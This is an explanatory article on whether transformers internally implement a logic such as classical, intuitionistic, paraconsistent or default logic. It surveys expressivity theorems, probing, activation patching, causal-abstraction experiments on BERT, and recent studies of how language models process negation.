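# Whether trained neural networks internally implement a particular logic

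## Logics, transformers and the inferences that tell logics apart

Logic is the study of which conclusions follow from which premises. A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that has learned from a great deal of text to predict how a text continues. Most of these models use a design called the transformer. Nobody writes rules of inference into a transformer, but language models handle "not", "if" and "therefore" well enough to prove theorems, although the same models can contradict themselves on simple questions. This has led researchers to look inside trained networks for anything that works like a logic.

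If researchers find something like a logic inside a network, they still have to ask which of the many logics it resembles. Rival logics agree on a large share of everyday inferences, such as the step from "A and B" to "A", so a model's getting this step right is not evidence for one logic over another. The useful test cases are the few inferences on which the logics disagree.

### Classical logic and its rivals

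The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* defines a logic as a formal language together with a consequence relation. The language determines what counts as a statement and how connectives such as "not", "and", "or" and "if … then" combine statements into longer ones. The consequence relation determines which conclusions follow from which premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) describes two ways to specify this relation. A deductive system lists rules, and a conclusion follows if the rules lead to it from the premises. A semantics assigns values to statements, and a conclusion follows if no assignment makes all the premises true and the conclusion false. For classical logic, the two methods classify the same arguments as valid, but they suggest different things to look for in a network, either a process that applies rules or internal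 states that behave like truth values.

Classical logic is the standard logic in mathematics and university courses. Every statement is either true or false, never both, and a truth table gives the value of each compound statement. "Not-A" is true when A is false. "A and B" is true when both parts are, and "A or B" when at least one is. "If A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, which makes it equivalent to "not-A or B"; logicians call this the material conditional. Truth tables are enough to check an inference. For example, modus ponens is the step from "if A then B" and A to B. Only one of the four ways to assign true and false to A and B makes both premises true, and B is true in that one, so the step is valid.

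Intuitionistic logic, which grew out of the work of the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, replaces truth with proof. Asserting "A or B" requires a proof of A or a proof of B. Asserting "if A then B" requires a method that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, and asserting "not-A" requires a method that turns any proof of A into a contradiction. The law of excluded middle, "A or not-A", then means that every statement can be proved or refuted, which Brouwer did not accept. Some of his counterexamples relied on problems that were unsolved at the time, such as Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians have since proved that theorem, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionistic Logic* explains that Brouwer objected to the general law, so his objection doesn't depend on any single example.

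Double negation elimination, the inference from not-not-A to A, also fails in intuitionistic logic, because a proof of not-not-A shows only that A cannot be refuted, which falls short of proving A. The opposite step, from A to not-not-A, is valid, and Brouwer proved that three negations reduce to one. Asking a model to simplify "not not not A" therefore cannot show whether it is classical or intuitionistic. No finite truth table captures intuitionistic logic, so it does not work by adding a third truth value, and a "neither true nor false" state found in a network would be something else.

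In classical logic, any statement B follows from A and not-A, even if B is unrelated to A. This is called the principle of explosion, and a logic is paraconsistent if explosion fails in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) stresses that this definition is purely negative and does not commit anyone to dialetheism, the view that some contradictions are true. A person may want a logic that can handle inconsistent information simply because people make mistakes and databases contain errors.

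The best-known example is LP, short for "Logic of Paradox", which the philosopher Graham Priest published in 1979. It has three values: true, false and both. Negation exchanges true and false and leaves "both" unchanged. From lowest to highest, the values are ordered false, both, true. "A and B" takes the lower of the two statements' values, and "A or B" takes the higher. True and both are the "designated" values, meaning that a statement with either one is at least true. An inference is valid if its conclusion has a designated value whenever all its premises do.

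The four-valued logic of Nuel Belnap and Michael Dunn adds the value "neither". Belnap had in mind a computer that stores reports from several sources, which may conflict or leave a question unanswered. *Four imprints of Belnap's useful four-valued logic in computer science* (Jakl, 2025) presents each value as a pair. The first entry records whether a statement has support, and the second whether it has something against it. "True" is (1, 0), "false" is (0, 1), "both" is (1, 1) and "neither" is (0, 0). Negation swaps the entries, so it leaves "both" and "neither" unchanged. "A and B" has support if each part has support, and has something against it if either part does. Truth and falsity are therefore separate quantities, whereas in classical logic each determines the other.

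The logics discussed so far are all monotonic, meaning that a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more premises are added. Nonmonotonic reasoning lacks this property, and everyday reasoning is often nonmonotonic. People who know that birds usually fly and are told that Tweety is a bird conclude that Tweety flies, but they withdraw the conclusion when they learn that Tweety is a penguin. This is a standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001), which covers a large family of systems. One of the most influential is Raymond Reiter's default logic (1980), which keeps classical logic for hard facts and adds default rules such as "if x is a bird, and nothing shows that x does not fly, conclude that x flies." Once Tweety is known to be a penguin, the fact that penguins do not fly shows that Tweety does not fly, so the rule no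 longer applies.

### Where the systems disagree

| Inference | Classical | Intuitionistic | LP | Belnap–Dunn | Default logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded middle: "A or not-A" always holds | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Double negation elimination: from not-not-A to A | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Explosion: from A and not-A to any B | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Disjunctive syllogism: from "A or B" and not-A to B | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
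| Modus ponens: from "if A then B" and A to B | yes | yes | no (material conditional) | no (material conditional) | yes |
| Modus tollens: from "if A then B" and not-B to not-A | yes | yes | no (material conditional) | no (material conditional) | yes |
| Monotonicity: added premises never cancel a conclusion | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

Intuitionistic logic has a strict standard of proof, but it keeps explosion as an axiom and needs it to derive disjunctive syllogism. Given "A or B" and not-A, the conclusion B is immediate if B holds, and if A holds, A and not-A together yield B by explosion. LP tolerates contradictions, but excluded middle is still valid in it. If A is both true and false, so are not-A and "A or not-A", and LP counts the value both as true. Excluded middle fails in Belnap–Dunn logic because A may have the value neither. In fact, no formula built from "not", "and" and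 "or" is always true in this logic, because every such formula has the value neither when all its basic statements do.

One assignment of values accounts for most of the failures in the LP and Belnap–Dunn columns. It gives A the value both and B the value false. Then A, not-A, "A or B" and the conditional "not-A or B" all have the value both, so they pass, but B does not. This refutes explosion, disjunctive syllogism and modus ponens. Modus tollens needs a different assignment, with A true and B both. The conditional and not-B then pass, but not-A is false.

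The conditional in these counterexamples is the material one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a remedy from relevant logic, a family of logics in which premises must have something to do with the conclusion. Relevant logicians add a new "if … then" that is not defined in terms of "not" and "or". Modus ponens and modus tollens both hold for this conditional, even in the presence of contradictions. So a network that always applies "if … then" rules correctly would be evidence against LP with the material conditional, but not against paraconsistent logic in general.

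The default logic column also needs a qualification. Its "yes" entries concern hard facts, whose consequences default logic takes from classical logic, so if the hard facts contradict each other, everything follows. Default rules behave differently from conditionals. The rule about birds supports the inference from "bird" to "flies", but not from "does not fly" to "not a bird". Other nonmonotonic systems avoid explosion. Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor (1970) proposed reasoning only from the largest consistent subsets of the premises. Suppose that, according to one report, the bridge is open and the toll is free, and according to another, the bridge is not open and the toll is free. No consistent subset contains both reports, but each report alone implies that the toll is free. On one version of the method, it therefore follows that the toll is free, but nothing follows about whether the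 bridge is open.

The kind of premises a test uses also matters. In LP, every counterexample to a classical inference involves a statement with the value "both". When the material is consistent, no statement has that value, and LP's truth tables are the classical ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most paraconsistent logicians accept classical inferences in consistent contexts anyway. Thousands of correct answers to ordinary logic puzzles therefore cannot show that a model is classical rather than paraconsistent. Only contradictory premises can do that, and separate experiments test how models respond to them.

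### How a contradiction comes to entail everything

The classic argument for explosion has only two steps, and each seems harmless, even though explosion itself looks like a mistake at first. Let A be "the bridge is open" and B be "Lisbon is in Norway".

1. A. The bridge is open. (Premise)
2. Not-A. The bridge is not open. (Premise)
3. A or B. The bridge is open or Lisbon is in Norway. (From line 1, by "or" introduction: if a statement holds, so does that statement or any other.)
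4. B. Lisbon is in Norway. (From lines 2 and 3, by disjunctive syllogism: one of the two holds, and it is not the first.)

The step to line 4 is invalid in LP. Suppose A has the value both and B has the value false. Lines 1 and 2 pass. Line 3 takes the higher of the two values, which is both, so it passes too, as "or" introduction requires. Line 4 is false and does not pass. Disjunctive syllogism assumes that the truth of not-A rules out A. That assumption fails when A can be both true and false, because "A or B" can then be true because of A, which gives no reason to believe B.

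The argument dates from long before the 1950s, though the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits it to C. I. Lewis in that decade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to William of Soissons in the twelfth century, and reports that logicians in Cologne resisted it in the late fifteenth century by rejecting disjunctive syllogism, as LP does.

Paulson (2024), in *Contradictions and the Principle of Explosion*, finds the informal version of the argument convincing but points out that it becomes circular when written in natural deduction, the usual textbook system of rules. In that system, using "A or B" requires deriving the conclusion from A and from B separately. Deriving B from A, given not-A, is already explosion. So the argument shows that anyone who accepts "or" introduction and disjunctive syllogism has already accepted explosion, but it gives no independent reason to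 accept disjunctive syllogism when the premises conflict.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on classical logic gives a second derivation of explosion, the principle that a contradiction entails any statement B. The derivation assumes A, not-A and not-B. These assumptions contain a contradiction, so the usual rule for negation allows the conclusion not-not-B, and double negation elimination then gives B. Intuitionistic logic lacks double negation elimination, so this derivation stops at not-not-B and the logic must include explosion as a separate principle. In LP, double negation elimination is valid, but the derivation fails at the earlier step, which infers not-not-B from a contradiction that was present without not-B.

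Other paraconsistent logics block explosion at other points. The first formal system, which Stanisław Jaśkowski published in 1948, treats premises as the contributions of different people to a discussion. One person may assert A and another not-A, but the two cannot be joined into the single statement "A and not-A", from which everything would still follow. LP allows them to be joined, but the combined statement does not entail everything. A reasoner who does not draw arbitrary conclusions from a contradiction might therefore be following Jaśkowski's logic, Priest's LP, Rescher and Manor's approach, or no logic at all.

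### Inside a transformer

A transformer's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, rather than statements, premises or connectives as such. The network turns each token into a vector, which is a list of typically several thousand numbers, and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen.

Each layer reads the vector at every token position, computes something from it, and adds the result back. The running total at a position is the residual stream. Leaving aside some rescaling, a layer does this to the vector x at each position:

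- x becomes x + (output of the attention heads)
- x becomes x + (output of the MLP)

Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, information an early layer adds can remain available to all later ones. This is why so much research on the inner workings of transformers looks for information in the stream.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a weight for that position and for every earlier one, takes a weighted average of information from those positions, and adds it to the stream. One head might bring information about "not" to the position of the verb it negates. In ordinary language models, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, which limits how they can handle retraction. In "The bridge is open. No, that was wrong", the correction cannot change the vectors already computed for the first sentence. It can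 only affect how later positions use them.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. Each of its many neurons takes a weighted sum of the entries of the vector, passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, and adds its own output vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. The nonlinearity matters for logic because a weighted sum alone cannot compute some truth tables. The standard example is "either A or B but not both".

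After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the last position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. The difference between two logits determines how many times more probable one token is than the other. If the difference is 2, the token with the higher logit is about 7.4 times as probable. Researchers who study inference often use a single difference, such as the one between the logits for "true" and "false" as the next word after a statement.

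### Probes, patching and written-out reasoning

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activations, which are the vectors and neuron values the network computes as it processes an input. To find out whether the residual stream contains information about whether a statement is true, researchers run the network on many statements they have labelled true or false and record the vector at a chosen layer and position. They then fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that w·x + b is positive for true statements and negative for false ones. If the probe also separates new statements correctly, w gives a direction in activation space that distinguishes true statements from false ones, called a truth direction.

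A probe's success can mislead in two ways. First, the probe may have learned to detect something that merely correlates with truth. If most of the false statements in the training set contain "not", a probe can score well by detecting polarity (whether a sentence is affirmative or negated), and it will then fail on true negated sentences. Careful studies test for this. Second, a network can contain information that has no effect on what it does.

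Activation patching deals with the second problem by intervening on the network's activations. Researchers choose two inputs that differ in one respect and lead to different outputs, such as one that the network completes with "true" and one that it completes with "false". They run the first input and save its activations. Then they run the second, replacing the activation at one place, such as the output of a single attention head, with the saved value from the first run. Suppose the logit of "true" minus the logit of "false" is +3 in the first run and −3 in the second, and the patch raises the second to +1.5. The patch has then recovered 4.5 of the 6 points, or 75% of the gap, so the head evidently carries much of what distinguishes the two inputs. A patch that has no effect is harder to interpret, since another part of the network may be carrying the same information.

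Patching shows that a component matters for a contrast, but not that the components together carry out a particular rule. To show that, researchers need to match parts of the network to the variables of a simpler algorithm. They call such a match a causal abstraction once it has been tested.

Both methods usually apply to a forward pass, one run of the network from input to next-token prediction. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps can depend on one another. If a conclusion takes ten successive applications of modus ponens and the model must give it as the next token, the network has to fit all ten into those layers or use a shortcut. Writing out the reasoning removes this limit, because each token the model produces is added to the input, so later forward passes can use the intermediate conclusions.

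This means the question about logic can have different answers for a single forward pass and for a longer generated text. A model may write a flawless classical proof over a thousand tokens even though no single pass contains anything like a classical consequence relation, because each pass only has to find a plausible next step in a format the model has seen many times. A model may also have a circuit that applies a rule correctly in one pass, yet make mistakes in longer arguments. Transcripts and activations therefore provide evidence about different claims.

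## When a network counts as implementing a logic

The claim that a network implements a logic can mean at least three things. The capacity claim is that the formulas of some logic describe exactly what networks of a given design can compute. It covers every network of that design, trained or untrained, and mathematicians establish it by proof. The encoding claim is that the activations of one trained network encode logical properties, such as whether a sentence contains a negation or whether a conclusion follows. Probes provide evidence for it. The implementation claim is that parts of the network carry out the steps of a logic, for example that a component takes "if A then B" together with A and produces B. Supporting it requires intervening on the network.

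These claims are largely independent. A design may be capable of a computation that no training run produces, and a network may encode a property that it never uses.

### Storing a rule and acting on it

Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* is about the difference between having a rule and applying it. The Tortoise accepts two premises: (A) things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing. It does not accept the conclusion (Z) that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to accept (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees and has C written down, but still does not accept Z. Achilles then asks it to accept (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts D too, but still not Z, and the list of premises grows without end.

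On a common reading, the dialogue shows that adding a rule of inference as another premise is no substitute for applying it. However many premises are added, the reasoner still has to move from them to the conclusion.

A transformer can represent a rule without applying it. A probe may recover "if A then B" from one vector in the residual stream and A from another, yet B may never appear because no attention head or MLP combines the two. Reciting the definition of modus ponens likewise shows only that a model can reproduce the definition. Conversely, a network could apply modus ponens reliably without any internal state that a probe would identify as the rule, just as a pocket calculator adds correctly through its wiring, without containing any statement of the rules of addition.

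### Logics that describe what transformers can compute

Several groups have proved capacity claims for simplified transformers. Most of their theorems treat a transformer as a device that reads a string of tokens and accepts or rejects it. A formal language is a set of strings, such as all strings of balanced parentheses, and these theorems establish which formal languages a given kind of transformer can recognise.

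The matching logics are temporal logics, whose formulas describe positions in a sequence. Linear temporal logic has operators such as "past" (something held at an earlier position), "yesterday" (it held at the position just before) and "since" (one thing has held ever since another did). Each formula defines a set of strings. For example, "past a", evaluated just after the end of a string, is true exactly when the string contains at least one a.

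Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, proved that one class of transformers recognises exactly the languages definable by formulas with the single operator "past". Every number in these transformers has fixed precision, so it takes one of finitely many values. Attention uses the softmax function, as in real models, but each position attends only to earlier positions and never to itself. The basic version also omits positional encodings, which mark each token's position in most transformers. Trained networks behaved as the theorem predicted. They were 100% accurate on strings longer than any in their training when the language was definable by these formulas, but made errors on other languages with every learning rate and random seed tested.

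A small change in the assumptions leads to a different logic. When every number has fixed precision, a head that spreads its attention over a very long string gives each position a weight that rounds to zero. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) avoids this by leaving the sums inside attention unrounded and rounding only the result. The resulting transformers match a counting logic called TL[#], in which #[φ] is the number of positions so far where φ holds, and formulas can add and compare these counts.

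Balanced parentheses make a good example. A string is balanced if both of these formulas are true at its last position:

- #[open] = #[close], so the totals agree
- #[#[open] < #[close]] = 0, so at no position have closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones

In the string "())(", the running count of opening parentheses after each token is 1, 1, 1, 2, and the count of closing ones is 0, 1, 2, 2. The totals agree at the end, but closing parentheses outnumber opening ones at the third position, so the outer count is 1 instead of 0 and the formula rejects the string. For "(())", the counts are 1, 2, 2, 2 and 0, 0, 1, 2, so both conditions hold.

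The formula has depth 2 because one count is nested inside another. Yang and colleagues proved that formulas of depth k correspond exactly to transformers with k layers, so two layers are enough. Roughly, heads in one layer attend evenly to all positions so far and compute what share of the tokens are opening or closing parentheses, and the MLP compares the shares. A head in the next layer checks whether the comparison failed at any position. The theorem also implies that deeper transformers can recognise patterns that shallower ones can't. For strings made of alternating blocks of a's and b's, it predicts that one layer can recognise the pattern with three blocks but not four, and that two layers can recognise it with four but not five. In experiments, one-layer transformers scored 100% on three blocks and 22% on four, and two-layer transformers scored 100% on four and 51% on five.

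If the sums inside attention are rounded as well, the transformer cannot recognise balanced parentheses, even when the nesting depth is limited. Li and Cotterell (2026), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers*, showed that restricting heads to nearby positions adds the operator "yesterday" to the logic. The transformer can then recognise strings such as "()()()", where the parentheses never nest, but not the language that allows one pair inside another. If each head instead picks out a single position, a simplification known as hard attention, the matching logic is full linear temporal logic.

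| Attention | Rounding | Matching logic |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax over all earlier positions | every value | linear temporal logic with "past" only |
| The same, plus heads that see only the previous position | every value | linear temporal logic with "past" and "yesterday" |
| Each head picks a single position | every value | full linear temporal logic |
| Softmax over all positions so far | every value except the sums inside attention | TL[#] |

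Even at this level, there is no single logic of the transformer, because what a transformer can compute also depends on how it is used. Language models generate text instead of accepting or rejecting it. In *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers*, Yang, Svete and colleagues (2025) found that the theorems mostly carry over to generation, but that softmax transformers with fixed precision can do strictly more as generators than as classifiers.

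None of this shows how a model infers one statement from another. The basic formulas of these logics are about which token is at which position. Given the input "If it rains, the street gets wet. It rains", TL[#] can express that "rains" occurs twice, but it has no formula meaning that it rains, and none for the relation between these premises and the conclusion that the street gets wet. Excluded middle holds in temporal logics because they use the classical "not", but it applies there to claims about tokens, for example, that the fourth token either is or is not an opening parenthesis. It doesn't follow that a model accepts "A or not-A" for the statements it reads.

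The theorems also do not favour one logic of statements over another. By Li and Cotterell's characterisation, a language belongs to the "past"-only class if a simple machine can recognise it without returning to a state it has left. Every finite set of strings meets this condition, including the set of all classically valid arguments of up to fifty tokens and the corresponding set for Priest's paraconsistent logic LP. In principle, transformers of this kind could recognise either set.

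### Networks as nonmonotonic reasoners

An older line of work comes closer to inference, because it derives a consequence relation from a network's behaviour. In *Nonmonotonic Inferences in Neural Networks* (1991), Christian Balkenius and Peter Gärdenfors treated patterns of activity as statements. One pattern includes another if every neuron is at least as active in it. To find what follows from a pattern, they held it fixed as input and let the network settle into a stable state. Every pattern that the stable state includes counts as a conclusion. Adding to the input can change the stable state so that an earlier conclusion disappears, which makes the relation nonmonotonic. Balkenius and Gärdenfors showed that the relation satisfies several basic principles logicians expect of nonmonotonic systems.

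Hannes Leitgeb's *Nonmonotonic Reasoning by Inhibition Nets* (2001) studied networks in which some connections can block others. Suppose "penguin" activates "bird", "bird" activates "flies", and "penguin" also blocks the connection from "bird" to "flies". Switching on "bird" alone switches on "flies". Switching on "penguin" switches on "bird" but leaves "flies" off. Leitgeb proved a correspondence between such networks and known systems of cumulative reasoning, in which adding a conclusion to the premises that support it does not change what else follows from them.

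These results concern real consequence relations, but the relations hold between states of small networks in which the theorist has decided which neuron stands for "bird". A transformer does not settle into a stable state during a forward pass, and nobody assigns its neurons to statements. Any network is also nonmonotonic in this sense if extra input can switch off part of its output, so nonmonotonicity is very weak evidence about how language models handle defaults such as "birds fly".

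### Decoding and causal use

Evidence for the encoding claim is easy to get, because the residual stream contains far more than a model needs for its answer. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) gave three vision-language models a picture and a yes-or-no question, such as whether the picture contained a blue sphere. Linear probes on the residual stream recovered the sphere's size and material, and the colours and number of the other objects, with almost perfect accuracy, though the question had asked about none of these. Only the sphere's position was harder to recover.

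A general-purpose model may be asked any follow-up question, so training puts little pressure on it to discard information early. If nearly everything is available, finding one more available property is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer. The same caution applies to a probe that detects polarity, or to the truth directions researchers have looked for in language models.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

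Causal abstraction, the tested match between a network's parts and an algorithm's variables, makes the implementation claim precise. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if every change to a variable has the same effect as the corresponding change to the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

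τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network (the low level) and H is the algorithm (the high level). An intervention i on the network corresponds to the intervention ω(i) on the algorithm, and "Run" gives the values from running either one. The function τ translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables. Researchers must therefore get the same values whether they intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm with it.

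Entailment under negation is a simple case to test. Every elm is a tree, so "This is an elm" entails "This is a tree". Negation reverses the direction, so "This is not a tree" entails "This is not an elm". An algorithm that classifies such pairs needs two variables. R records whether the word in the premise is narrower or broader than the word in the conclusion, and N records whether the sentences contain "not". The answer is "entailment" if the premise's word is narrower and the sentences do not contain "not", or if it is broader and they do. Otherwise the answer is "neutral", meaning that the conclusion does not follow.

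Suppose researchers hypothesize that the network stores R in the vector at a certain layer and position. They can test this with an interchange intervention, which uses activation patching to copy that vector from a run on one input (the source) into a run on another (the base). They predict the output by making the same swap in the algorithm.

| Run | R | N | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "This is not a tree", so "This is not an elm" | broader | yes | entailment |
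| Source: "This is a pug", so "This is a dog" | narrower | no | entailment |
| Base with R from the source | narrower | yes | neutral |

Neither ordinary run outputs "neutral". If the vector encoded only the source's final answer, the output would still be "entailment" and the hypothesis would fail. It would also fail if the vector encoded both R and N, because the swap would then copy the source's lack of negation too. For a perfect match, the prediction has to hold for every pair of inputs, but researchers often report the share of pairs for which it holds, called interchange intervention accuracy.

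### The first experiments on negation

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, ran this test on BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. Their dataset, MoNLI, contains 2,678 pairs of sentences that differ in one word, where one of the two words is more general than the other. In 1,202 pairs the word falls under "not". (The "Mo" stands for monotonicity, which here means the direction of entailment and has nothing to do with nonmonotonic logic.)

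After training on SNLI, a standard collection of inference examples, BERT scored 94.4% on the MoNLI pairs without negation and 2.2% on those with it. Guessing would give about 50%, so BERT was almost always treating negated sentences as if "not" were absent. Little in SNLI would have corrected this, since only 38 of its examples have a negation in both sentences. After further training on negated pairs, BERT scored 90.0% on negated pairs with words that were not in that training, and still scored 90.5% on SNLI.

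The researchers then probed 36 locations inside the retrained model and recovered R at 34 of them, which would suggest that the variable is almost everywhere. For the interventions, they chose the most promising location, in the third layer at the position of the changed word in the conclusion, and made about seven million swaps there. They found four groups, of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, within which every swap had the effect the algorithm predicts. If the swaps had changed the output at random, the expected number of such groups with more than 20 examples would have been below one hundred-millionth.

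The match was not due to chance, but it was small. The largest group covered less than 4% of MoNLI and involved 13 of its 69 narrower words. Geiger and colleagues concluded that BERT "at least partially embeds" a theory of negation. They had not searched every location or every possible group, so the true match may have been larger.

A follow-up, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021), used harder sentences that combine "every", "some", "no" and "not every" with adjectives and negations. BERT scored 88% on them, against 46% for an LSTM, an older kind of network. The candidate algorithm was a tree that works out how matching words in the premise and conclusion relate, then does the same for phrases, and then for the whole sentences. For each variable in the tree, the researchers took 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly, tried all million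 ordered pairs, and looked for the largest set in which every swap worked. They found sizeable sets in BERT for almost every variable, and much smaller sets in the LSTM. Probes again recovered information at nearly every location, but the interventions worked at only a few.

Geiger and colleagues tested each variable separately, so the experiment does not show that BERT runs the whole tree. The results also come from a small model with special training, and they are several years old. Neither study could distinguish the candidate logics on negation, because classical and intuitionistic logic both allow the step from "every elm is a tree" to "whatever is not a tree is not an elm". Even a perfect match on MoNLI would have fitted both.

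### The triviality objection

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued around 1990 that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is acceptable, almost anything implements any computation. Searle's example was a wall that counts as running a word processor. Causal abstraction is meant to rule this out by requiring the mapping to also predict the effects of interventions correctly. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed that this requirement is not enough.

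The difficulty comes from how researchers look for variables. Networks usually spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other information, so swapping whole neurons fails. Researchers instead apply a reversible function, called an alignment map, to the activations, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and reverse the function. They train the map so that the swaps have the predicted effects. The map is often a rotation of the activation space, which changes only the directions along which they measure the activations.

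If there is no limit on the map, Sutter and colleagues proved, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Every layer preserves enough information to identify the input.
- Every output is reachable from some state of each layer.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
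- The network solves the task.

The middle conditions explain why the theorem holds. Since the activations identify the input, a sufficiently complex map can compute everything the algorithm would compute from that input. Since every output is reachable, the map can then return activations that produce the algorithm's output. In such a case the map carries out the algorithm's computation, and the network does little more than store the input.

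Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. One task was to continue sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order in which the names appear. With a complex alignment map, interchange accuracy reached 100% on untrained language models with random weights. With a linear map, accuracy was nearly perfect only for the fully trained model, and it roughly tracked how well the model did the task.

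One reply is that such a map has only memorised its examples. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on some names and tested it on others, it failed. Geiger and colleagues, who build on this point, accept the theorem and grant that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. But they argue that an implementation explains behaviour only if it helps to predict the system's behaviour in new cases. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether those two answers are the same. If the child really compares the two judgments, the same ability should carry over to arrows pointing up or down. If researchers have to refit a mapping for arrows, it has not captured that ability.

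The same paper sets out three conditions for an internal state to represent something. The state must carry the information, the system must use it for the task, and the state must be able to be wrong. The last condition suggests a test that simple accuracy scores don't provide. If a model wrongly encodes "poodle" as broader than "dog", it should give wrong answers about poodles, and "not" should reverse those wrong answers just as it reverses right ones.

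Another reply is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations or other linear functions, to which the theorem doesn't apply. This helps, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that it isn't sufficient. The researchers imagine adding a neuron to an ordinary language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine. Nothing uses the neuron's output, so the model behaves exactly as before. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural, and a linear map can combine the neuron and this direction into a single feature. Replacing that feature's activation for "the man" with its activation for "the woman" then changes "is" to "are", as if the model made verbs plural after feminine nouns. The researchers found such spurious features in real models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

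The same trick could work on the elm example. A network might have one unused direction that separates narrower words from broader ones, and another that controls the answer. A map that combines the two would pass every test on affirmative sentences. Adding negated sentences makes the trick harder, because the same swap must then push the answer the opposite way. This is a reason to test a variable in combination with others rather than alone.

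### Criteria for later evidence

Given this dispute, evidence that a language model implements part of a logic has to meet three requirements. One is causal effect, which means that changing an activation has to change the output as the rule predicts, preferably in cases where the predicted answer differs from the answers in both original runs. Even a perfectly accurate probe cannot meet this requirement on its own.

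The match also has to generalise to new content. If researchers locate a variable using sentences about dogs and trees, the same swap should work for words, topics and phrasings they did not use. Inference rules do not depend on subject matter, so a match that holds only for familiar nouns is more likely to reflect knowledge about those nouns than an inference rule. The groups of examples in the MoNLI experiment met the causal requirement, but the largest contained 13 words, so they provided little evidence of generalisation.

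Finally, researchers have to restrict the mapping between network and algorithm, and choose the restriction before they see the results. They can check how much of their success comes from the search for a mapping itself by repeating the search on an untrained network, or for an algorithm that the network should not contain. A restricted search can also miss a rule that the network does implement. If researchers allow only linear maps, for example, they may miss a variable stored in a form that no linear map can isolate. A failed search is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one, because the network may either lack the rule or carry it out in some other form.

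## How language models compute negation

The MoNLI experiments showed that BERT could learn to reverse an entailment under "not", but they used one small model and pairs of sentences that differed in a single word. Several studies from 2026 trace negation through larger models that generate text. Their findings agree on roughly where "not" takes effect, but differ on what the network does with it.

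### Negation benchmarks since BERT

Allyson Ettinger's *What BERT is not* (2019) gave BERT prompts such as "A robin is a ___", which "bird" makes true, and "A robin is not a ___", which "tree" makes true. The items came from a 1983 experiment by Ira Fischler and colleagues, who recorded people's brain responses to such sentences. One early response indicated that "bird" fit better than "tree" even after "not", so neural networks aren't alone in strongly associating "robin" with "bird". Ettinger also pointed out that almost anything can follow "A robin is not a", so there is no single right answer to score, which is a difficulty for every later benchmark.

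Truong and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3 and similar models were often insensitive to negation, according to a review in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026). Larger models did no better, or even worse, unless they had been trained to follow instructions. García-Ferrero and colleagues built a set of about 400,000 sentences the same year and found that further training helped without fully solving the problem. The 2026 paper adds that accuracy changes greatly when a prefix replaces the word "not" and the meaning stays the same, although this change should not affect an operation on truth values.

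Results on whole arguments are better. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), the models with the highest overall scores generally handled inferences with negation well. Exceptions included GPT-4o models, which scored at or below chance on three of the seven argument patterns with negation when the prompt contained no worked examples.

### Suppression and construction

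*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Without "not", a network can answer by adding up associations, because "animal" and "amphibian" each raise the score of "frog". "Not" can attach to any concept, so it has no useful associations of its own and has to change what "amphibian" contributes.

Zhou and colleagues compared two hypotheses about how language models compute negation. Under the suppression hypothesis, the network raises the scores of animals in general and then lowers those of amphibians. Under the construction hypothesis, it first builds a vector for "not an amphibian", which raises the scores of suitable answers such as "dog". Researchers had previously found attention heads in transformers that lower the scores of the tokens they attend to, which supported the suppression hypothesis.

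The dataset has 648 entries, made from 162 questions with four phrasings each. Each entry pairs a negated prompt with an affirmative one, such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a", and gives one correct answer for each. In this example, the answer is "dog" for the negated prompt and "frog" for the affirmative one. The researchers tested six base models of about seven billion parameters each. Base models are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants.

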